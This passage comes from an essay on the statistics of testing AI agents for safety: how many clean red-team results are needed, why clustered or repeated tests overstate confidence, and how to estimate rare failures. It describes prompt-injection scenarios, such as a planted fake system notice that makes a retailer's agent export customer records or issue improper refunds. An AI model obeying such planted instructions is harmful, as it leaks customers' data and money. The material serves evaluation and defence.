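where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between templates. At ρ = 0, variants of a template are no more alike than any other tests. At ρ = 1, all the variants of a template pass or all fail. Dividing n by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With 25 variants per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the tests carry about 29% of their nominal information, and the retailer's 417 are worth about 123.

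The correlation may be higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom chatbots mention in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. At that correlation, its 2,400 responses provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested its methods on simulated agent results with correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8.

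The design effect describes how much an average varies, but the exact formula needs the probability of seeing no failures at all. Replacing 417 tests with the reduced count of 123 in that formula would give an upper bound of 2.4% for a clean result, but the design effect does not justify that substitution. According to *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), a dataset has no single effective sample size, because the amount of information depends on the question. In one of its experiments, the same 1,000 rows gave as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

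A beta-binomial model calculates the probability of a clean result directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) whose average is p and whose spread matches ρ. The chance that all m variants of one template pass is the product, for i from 0 to m − 1, of the terms

1 − p(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + iρ)

The first variant, with i = 0, contributes 1 − p, the same as an independent test. Each later variant adds less evidence. At ρ = 0.1, the eleventh variant counts for about half a test and the twenty-fifth for about a quarter. The 417 tests, built from 17 templates, then count for about as much as 208 independent tests, and if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%. That is about twice the 0.72% for independent tests, but well below the 2.4% from the reduced count. At ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial bound would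 be about 4.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on simulated clustered results, and only a Bayesian version of this model had the right coverage at every sample size. The model still needs a value for ρ, and a test with no failures gives almost no information about ρ because the results don't differ between templates. The tester has to estimate ρ from other categories or earlier versions of the agent, or report the bound for several values of ρ.

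Repeated responses to the same prompt cause the same problem as templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses a result that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic had collected five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

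Kaur gives stricter advice about human attackers. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first expert learned. A campaign of 100 messages with no failures would therefore count as n = 1, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. The campaign still has some value, because a skilled attacker may be far more likely than a scripted prompt to find a fault, but the number of messages doesn't measure that advantage.

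### How often a bad agent passes

A risk team can also start from a failure rate it would consider unacceptable and calculate how often an agent with that rate would show no failures in the test. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. It comes from the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, with p set to the unacceptable rate. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

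| True failure rate | 20 tests | 417 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 1.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 12% | 7.4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 66% | 59% | 12% |

A few hundred tests will usually catch an agent that fails 1% of the time, but will usually miss one that fails 0.1% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying an agent below 5%, a tester needs 299 independent tests if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Detecting much rarer failures requires a different approach.

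Kaur uses these figures to argue against both treating a clean result as proof of safety and dismissing it as worthless. How much a clean result should change a risk team's mind depends on which failure rates the team is choosing between. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, but only 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails 0.05% of the time as from one that fails 0.1% of the time. A team that thought the two rates equally likely before the test would learn a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

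Even a test with one failure can be reassuring. One failure in 520 prompts is about seven times as likely at a 0.5% failure rate as at a 1% rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average.

The strength of evidence a team should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur works through a case in which deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the team initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The team should then deploy only if the evidence favours the lower rate by 100 to 1, which takes 915 tests without a failure. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% by the same margin would take 9,204 such tests.

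Clean results on separate stages of an attack are harder to interpret. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Testers often start the agent at each stage in turn, since it would rarely get through all of them in one run. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure during the full task sends it back to the beginning, these results are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

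The same reasoning could apply to a fraudster who must get past the retailer's identity check, change the card on an account, and then obtain a refund. If the changed card stays on the account after a failed refund request, the fraudster can retry the refund without repeating the earlier steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that their bounds hold only if success at each stage is no more likely in deployment than in the test, which the test itself cannot establish.

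### Why quarterly changes are often noise

Comparing two failure rates takes many more tests than bounding one, because both rates are uncertain. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model that fails 1% of the time and another that fails half as often. With AdvBench's 520 prompts for each model, the power was about 23%, so the comparison would miss the halved failure rate more than three times in four. A tester would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach the customary 80%. With 417 tests per version, the retailer's vendor would detect such an improvement about one time in five.

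Suppose that the retailer's agent never changes and that its true failure rate for unsafe tool calls is exactly 6 in 417. A new set of 417 tests each quarter would produce three failures or fewer about 15% of the time and nine or more about 15% of the time. The vendor could therefore report that failures had fallen by half in one quarter and risen by half in another. If all 14 categories had this true failure rate, the measured rate in about four of them would be at least 50% above or below it in a typical quarter.

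A simple check works when both quarters have the same number of tests. If the agent has not changed, each failure is equally likely to fall in either quarter. When failures go from six to one, the chance that so few of the seven would fall in the second quarter is 8 in 128, or 6.3%, just above the usual 5% threshold. When they go from six to zero, the chance is 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which is below the threshold. After a quarter with six failures, then, only a quarter with none would be convincing evidence of improvement on its own.

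If AIUC's 10% threshold for formal approval of a change refers to the failure rate, a single extra failure would trigger it, even though one extra failure is almost no evidence that risk has increased.

Testers can learn more from the same number of tests by running both versions on identical tests and comparing the results test by test. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the difficulty of each test then affects both versions alike and largely cancels out. If the new version passes five tests that the old one failed and fails none that the old one passed, the vendor has better evidence than the two totals alone could provide. The advantage is smaller if the agent's responses vary a lot from run to run.

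Both versions should also run at the same time. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) simulated tests of agent skills, which are packages of instructions meant to improve an agent's performance. A properly designed test wrongly approved about 5% of useless skills. The same test approved 65% of them when it compared the agent using the skill with stored results from before the underlying model had improved, because the model's improvement was counted as an effect of the skill. A vendor who compares this quarter's results with last quarter's can make the same mistake if the foundation model's developer updated it in between.

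### Testing until the agent passes

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes 417 tests cleanly 12.4% of the time. If a vendor tests this agent in four independent rounds without changing it, the chance of at least one clean round is

1 − (1 − 0.124)⁴ ≈ 41%

A vendor who published only the clean round would be reporting a real result, but a buyer who applied the 3/n rule to it would be wrong to claim 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.72%. The rate in this example is below 0.72%, but an agent with a higher rate can also produce a clean round. At a true rate of 0.8%, the chance of at least one clean round in four is about 13%, whereas a 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The correct calculation uses all 1,668 tests. The 0.5% agent would fail about eight of them on average, and its chance of four clean rounds is only about 1 in 4,300.

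Stopping a single round when the results look good has a similar effect. In simulations in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, testers who checked the results after every new variant and stopped as soon as the skill seemed to help approved up to 34.5% of useless skills. *CORE-RL* recommends starting with a small test and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. That saves money, but the tester has to use a method that allows for repeated checks, because the binomial bound assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance.

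Vendors can also search across versions of an agent for one that passes. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated 100 candidate replacements for a model, each slightly worse than the permitted margin. When any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test could be released, 97.5% of the simulations ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. A vendor can avoid needing this correction by choosing the best candidate on one set of tests, then certifying only that candidate, once, on a fresh set.

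If the vendor has really fixed the agent, it can reasonably leave the earlier failures out of the new rate, because they came from the old version, provided that it tests the repaired agent properly. Rerunning only the failed tests until they pass, as AIUC reportedly does, is a weak check when responses vary from run to run. Suppose that each of the six attacks that got an improper refund works 30% of the time. If the vendor changes nothing and reruns each attack until the agent resists it, it has about an 85% chance of clearing all six within three reruns of each.

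A better retest runs each of those attacks many times. Nine clean runs of one attack put the upper bound on its success rate at 28%, and 59 put it at 5%. The tester should also write new variants, in case the vendor has blocked only the original wording, and retest the other categories, in case the fix has broken something else. A clean result on 417 new, independent tests would again support a bound of 0.72%.

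How the vendor fixed the failures is also evidence. If the vendor added a line to the agent's instructions telling it to be careful with refunds, the new tests are almost the only evidence that failures have become rarer. If ordinary software now rejects every refund to a card that was not used for the order, an engineer can inspect the rule, and the retailer has reason to expect fewer losses regardless of how many attacks the tester tried.

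## Why do rare catastrophic failures escape pass rates?

Suppose each of the retailer's conversations has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a data breach that might close the business. At a million conversations a year, the retailer should expect ten breaches a year. If the tests are a representative sample of those conversations, the agent still has a 99.6% chance of passing all 417 tests for data leakage. If the tester devoted all 5,835 tests to data leakage, the agent would have a 94% chance of passing every one.

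By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about three million clean, independent tests to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. A vendor running 5,835 tests a quarter would take about 128 years. Even that bound would be too weak for the retailer, because an agent that causes a breach once in a million conversations has a 63% chance of causing at least one in a year. If the retailer can accept a 1% chance of a breach each year, the failure rate must be below about 1 in 100 million. For N uses of the agent and an acceptable chance q of any failure,

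clean tests needed ≈ 3N / q

If q is 1%, the test must include 300 times as many conversations as the year of use it is meant to cover. For this retailer, that means 300 million test conversations.

These figures assume that the tests resemble ordinary conversations, which adversarial tests do not. A planted instruction is probably much more likely to cause a breach than a question about a parcel. If the tests set off the fault 1,000 times as often as ordinary conversations do, the agent would fail 1% of them, and 417 tests would almost certainly reveal it. Well-chosen attacks can therefore find faults that are very rare in use. If the agent passes every test, the result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much more likely the attacks were than ordinary conversations to set off an undiscovered fault.

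### How far a clean result changes the odds

Kaur's boundary between what tests can and cannot show comes from comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the agent's failure rate is p, which is too high. Under the second, it is rp, where r is a fraction. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the safer agent fails half as often. The chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − rp)ⁿ in the second. Their ratio is

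Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A risk team that sees a clean result should multiply its odds in favour of the higher rate by Λ. If Λ is close to 1, the team has learned almost nothing. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, it needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

The same formula gives the lowest failure rate for which N clean tests can meet the goal, about −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]. For 100,000 tests and a modest goal of halving the odds, Kaur gets 1.4 failures in 100,000. If the failure is rarer than that, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds. The retailer's breach, at 1 in 100,000, is just below this limit. A team that thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 49.3% chance after 5,835 clean tests.

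The earlier comparison on 520 prompts showed that a clean result is strong evidence at higher failure rates. The table gives Kaur's results for a wider range of rates, as odds between each rate and half that rate.

| Higher rate | Odds from no failures | Odds from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
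| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 for the lower rate | 2.0 to 1 for the higher rate |

Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Between about 0.13% and 0.27%, one failure counts against the agent, but less strongly than a clean result would have counted in its favour. Above about 0.27%, one failure also favours the safer hypothesis, because the less safe agent would probably have failed more often.

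For rarer failures, a clean result barely changes the odds, but a single failure nearly doubles them. This is a good reason to test for catastrophic failures even when passing would prove almost nothing.

### What the boundary depends on

Kaur's figure of 1.4 in 100,000 rests on several choices. The table changes one at a time.

| Choice | Boundary, in failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Kaur's example | 1.4 |
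| The safer agent never fails | 0.7 |
| The safer agent fails only 10% less often | 6.9 |
| The evidence must favour the lower rate by 100 to 1 | 9.2 |
| The budget is 10 million tests | 0.014 |

Comparing an agent with a safer one that fails half as often contributes little to the problem, because comparing it with a perfect agent instead only halves the boundary. An agent that causes a breach once in 100,000 conversations passes all 5,835 representative tests 94% of the time, and a perfect agent always does. A clean result therefore favours the perfect agent by only 1.06 to 1, and it can't favour any other safer agent by more.

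A clean result is still useful, because most risk teams start out unsure whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 5,835 tests only 0.3% of the time, so a clean result nearly rules that rate out, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

Kaur derives the standard of evidence from the stakes:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

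Here L is how many times worse it would be to deploy an unsafe agent than to delay a safe one, and O is the team's odds, before the test, that the agent has the higher rate. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of L. Starting from even odds, the team would need only twice as many tests if deploying an unsafe agent were 10,000 times as bad as a delay instead of 100 times. If the failure were 100 times rarer, it would need 100 times as many. Severity makes testing harder mostly by lowering the acceptable failure rate.

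The odds before the test matter just as much. If other evidence had already put the chance of the higher rate at 1 in 100, and L were 100, τ would be 1 and the team would need no clean tests. An agent can therefore be safe enough even if tests could never show it. Kaur argues that in such cases the argument for safety must rest on evidence other than benchmarks.

The boundary also assumes independent tests, and it is higher for a suite that contains many variants of the same attack.

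The weakest part of the argument is the budget of 100,000 tests, which could be larger. Three million automated tests at a cent each would cost $30,000. Writing three million attacks different enough to count as independent would be harder than paying for the tests. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would also wrongly flag about 30,000 responses, which people would then have to read.

With any of these choices, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. Kaur says the boundary would move if someone showed that adaptive testing needs fewer tests than this for rare failures. Several methods are meant to get past the limit, but they require further assumptions.

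How often models help with chemical or biological weapons is disputed and largely unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't claim that the rate is below 1.4 in 100,000. If it is, the limit also applies to the model developer's tests, which are AIUC-1's main evidence in that category.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this limit long before anyone sold AI agents. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

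Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. In their example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

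Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem, because each fix removes one of the more frequent remaining bugs, so the next takes longer to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

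Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. AI agents share part of this advantage, because a tester can run many conversations at once. If each conversation took a minute and the tester ran 1,000 at a time, the retailer's 300 million tests would take about seven months. The vendor would have to leave the agent unchanged throughout, and the tester would still need enough realistic and varied conversations.

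Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%. By the same formula, if the retailer's agent passed 5,835 representative tests, it would have a 0.6% chance of completing a million conversations without a breach.

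That is too pessimistic for most agents, because a risk team usually knows something about how the vendor built them. But Littlewood and Strigini show that this knowledge would have to justify nearly all of the team's confidence. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing must essentially have believed it before the test began.

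They found the usual sources of such a belief weak. If a company's method had produced ten highly reliable systems out of ten, their formula would give the next system a 92% chance of being as reliable, and few companies can show even that record. Combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but in their view not dramatically.

Another approach is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the retailer's agent and a separate filter each miss one attack in 1,000. If they miss attacks independently, only one in a million gets past both. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence. They describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that two should fail together only about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were one in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the mistake.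 In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were much more common than expected from independent failures. An attack worded well enough to get past the retailer's agent may get past the filter for the same reason.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on such high reliability. UK nuclear guidelines at the time allowed engineers to assume, at best, that safety-critical software would fail once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate safety mechanisms. The retailer could similarly use ordinary software to stop the agent from opening more than one customer's record in a conversation, which would limit the damage from any single failure.

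### What 271 million driverless miles can show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. The third column gives the distance that cars would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse than human drivers. The last column is for cars that have 20% fewer of these events than human drivers.

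| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no events | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that developers' cars were safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

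A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that caused an injury. Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, and Waymo's cars had about 3, or 95% fewer.

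An independent study supports the overall finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

These results are convincing partly because the improvement is so large and, as Waymo points out, a large difference reaches statistical significance sooner than a small one. Injury crashes were also common enough to count, since human drivers would have had about a thousand.

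Deaths are still so rare that Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone. Human drivers would average about three deaths over this distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles they required. The very large reduction in serious injuries makes it plausible that deaths have fallen too, but it is not a direct measurement of deaths.

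The analysis covers surface streets, not freeways, and combines many versions of the software. A new version with a rare but deadly fault would hardly change the average at first. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, including a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

Waymo could collect this evidence only by putting cars on public roads. A company can learn from use this way if it can tolerate the failures it is counting. The retailer could estimate its rate of improper refunds from the first few months of real conversations, but it can't wait for several data breaches to estimate how often they happen.

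### One failure in 417

An agent that fails one of 417 tests has a pass rate of 99.8%, whether it gave a customer a $5 refund they weren't owed or sent the whole customer database to a stranger. An agent that failed six of the tests, all by giving such refunds, would have a lower pass rate than one that failed only by sending out the database.

Counting losses in dollars helps only if the tests include the worst failures. Suppose the retailer's agent makes a $100 improper refund in 1% of attempts and causes a $2 million breach in 1 of every 100,000. The average loss per attempt is $1 from refunds and $20 from breaches. In a set of 417 attempts, the tester will typically see about four improper refunds and has a 99.6% chance of seeing no breach. The tester will therefore usually estimate the average loss at about $1 per attempt, when it is actually $21.

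Crash counts have the same weakness. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported to the US government, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo therefore reports injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries separately. A tester should also count minor failures separately, so that they don't hide the catastrophic ones. But this leaves far fewer events to count. In Kalra and Paddock's study, a developer needs about 170 times as many clean miles to demonstrate safety on deaths as on crashes.

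### Faults that an attacker can trigger

The failures considered so far are random, such as when an unusual but innocent question makes the agent show one customer's address to another. Their probability per conversation is the right quantity to use, even if it is too small to measure. Attackers can cause a different kind of failure.

Butler and Finelli observe that a program handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably from its surroundings. An aircraft's software receives inputs from the weather and from a pilot who isn't looking for bugs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs to find them.

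Suppose that a fake system notice with one particular layout always makes the retailer's agent export its customer records, and that 1 in 100,000 of the tester's possible attacks uses this layout. The measured failure rate would almost certainly be zero, but a thief who discovered the layout would succeed every time. The 1 in 100,000 depends on how the tester generates attacks, and thieves could use the layout far more often.

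Kaur illustrates the general problem with a fault that occurs only in one region of possible inputs. Tests may include almost no inputs from that region even if nearly all inputs in real use come from it. Passing every test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester has reason to think the test inputs resemble those in real use.

A risk team needs to ask whether a rare catastrophic fault exists, how much effort an attacker would need to find it, and how much damage it would allow before someone stopped it. Random prompts are a poor way to answer the first question. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce a certain harmful output under some method of attack with the hypothesis that it cannot. If a tester reproduces the output by a procedure that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by up to 100 to 1. A clean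 result on random prompts barely favours the second, because a model that can produce the output would probably pass too.

An unsuccessful search by skilled attackers can provide better evidence. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the evidence favours safety by 9 to 1. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same ratio. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence. To justify the 90% figure, the testers would have to run campaigns against a positive control, a system known to have the fault.

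Even if the notice worked on only 30% of attempts, a thief who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of success.

A tester who ran 50,000 attacks and found one such trigger could report a pass rate of 99.998%, but a copy of the attack would be much more useful to the retailer than that figure.

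## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated another way?

The retailer would need about 300 million tests without a breach to show by direct testing that a breach happens less than once in 100 million conversations. Researchers in AI safety and software reliability have developed several methods that need fewer tests. Each method replaces most of the missing tests with an assumption, so a risk team has to judge the assumption as well as the result.

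### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A passed test doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a small set of queries and measure each one's elicitation probability, the chance that it draws a bad response. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

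The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. They then fit a straight line to the points and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of data if the points are far enough into the tail.

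Suppose the worst of 100 requests makes the retailer's agent reveal another customer's address once in a million (10^6) tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4) tries. The tenfold increase in requests cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase will cut the remaining exponent by a third.

| Number of different requests | Chance that the worst one succeeds per try |
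|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250. Underestimates give a developer false confidence, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

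Most of these experiments counted only one fixed sentence as a bad response, because the likelihood of a model writing that sentence can be computed in a single step from its probabilities. The same information worded differently didn't count. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses per query and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But 100 responses cannot measure a probability much below 1%, so this accuracy applies to queries that already fail fairly often.

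Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users whose queries change after launch. Their forecasts are also sensitive to which ten queries rank highest in the sample. Hidden triggers are harder to forecast. If 1 in 100,000 possible attacks contains the one fake notice that always makes the agent export its customer records, a sample of 1,000 attacks has a 1% chance of including it. In the other 99% of samples, the line formed by the ten worst attacks would not reflect the trigger at all.

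### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling is an older statistical method for rare events. The tester deliberately makes the system worse, counts the failures, and gives each one less weight according to how much less likely the original system was to produce it:

estimated failure rate = average of J(R; P) × p(R) / q(R)

Here J is the judge's verdict, and p(R) and q(R) are the probabilities that the original and altered systems, respectively, give response R. Suppose an altered version of the retailer's agent sends money to a thief in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those responses. The 100 failures then count as 0.01 of a failure in 1,000 runs, so the original's estimated failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Running the original agent 1,000 times would almost certainly have produced no failures.

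Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make very small language models, with one to four layers, choose a particular word. The true probabilities, which they found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling did better than fitting a curve to the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton could calculate the weights that importance sampling needs because they had specified exactly how often each input occurred, which nobody can do for customers' messages.

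Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest words, so it returned an estimate of zero. An alternative method from Wu and Hilton's paper tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people auditing catastrophic risks may prefer the overestimate, which seems right when a missed failure does far more harm than a false alarm.

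Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often larger models give harmful responses (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). They shifted each model's internal activity in a direction that weakens refusals, then corrected the estimates for the shift. This gave about the same estimates as brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

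Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could move these probabilities by several orders of magnitude. Rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised one model's chance of answering it from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore shows little about the request in general. The researchers forecast the worst case among unseen wordings quite well, but doing so for a real launch would be much harder. Their unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the one they had measured, and because they split the rewordings at random, versions of the same question probably appeared in both sets.

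In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model fails by retraining a copy of it to fail more often. They checked their estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, against independent estimates. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and many of the events were simple, such as whether certain words appeared.

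The estimates in all these studies depend on the altered system failing in the same ways as the original. If the altered agent seldom takes the original agent's most likely route to a breach, the estimate will usually be too low. It may also look stable, because the responses that would correct it hardly ever appear.

A vendor who builds on a closed model usually can't alter it, but the method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only the model's responses. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, create variations of them, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, five rounds reach the worst 1 in 100,000. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessively long responses. This works because length increases gradually,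 so the tester can tell which prompts are getting closer to the limit. The tester can't do that for a breach that either happens or doesn't. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Carrying a bound over from deliberately hard tests

Adversarial testers also make failures more common, but they don't know by how much. If they knew that their tests provoked a failure at least A times as often as ordinary use, they could simply divide:

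upper bound in ordinary use = upper bound on the tests / A

The retailer's 417 tests for data leakage produced no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.72% on the failure rate in tests. If failures were 1,000 times as common in tests as in ordinary conversations (A = 1,000), the bound for ordinary conversations would be about 1 in 140,000. A would have to be about 720,000 for the bound to reach the retailer's target of 1 in 100 million.

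A tester can't calculate A directly for a rare failure, because A is the failure rate on the tests divided by the failure rate in use, and the rate in use is what the tester wants to find out. The tester could measure A for a common failure and assume it also holds for a rare one. For example, the retailer could compare improper refunds in the tests with improper refunds in the first months of real conversations. But planted notices that make improper refunds 1,000 times more likely might make a data breach only ten times more likely, or no more likely at all.

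An OpenAI study offers some evidence that such a ratio does not stay constant. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting how a new model would behave in ChatGPT. One method used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, close to chance. Having the new model answer a representative sample of past conversations gave the correct direction 92% of the time for the same types. If the ratio between failure rates on challenging prompts and in ordinary use had been constant, the two rates would have moved in the same direction almost every time.

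The ratio is probably unstable partly because developers fix the failures they find in testing. Suppose the retailer's agent fails 1% of the tests and 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that A is 1,000. The vendor then removes 99% of the test failures but only half of the failures in use, which reduces A to 20. A risk team that still used 1,000 would estimate the failure rate in use at 1 in 10 million, when it is 1 in 200,000.

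### Campaigns that separate faulty systems from sound ones

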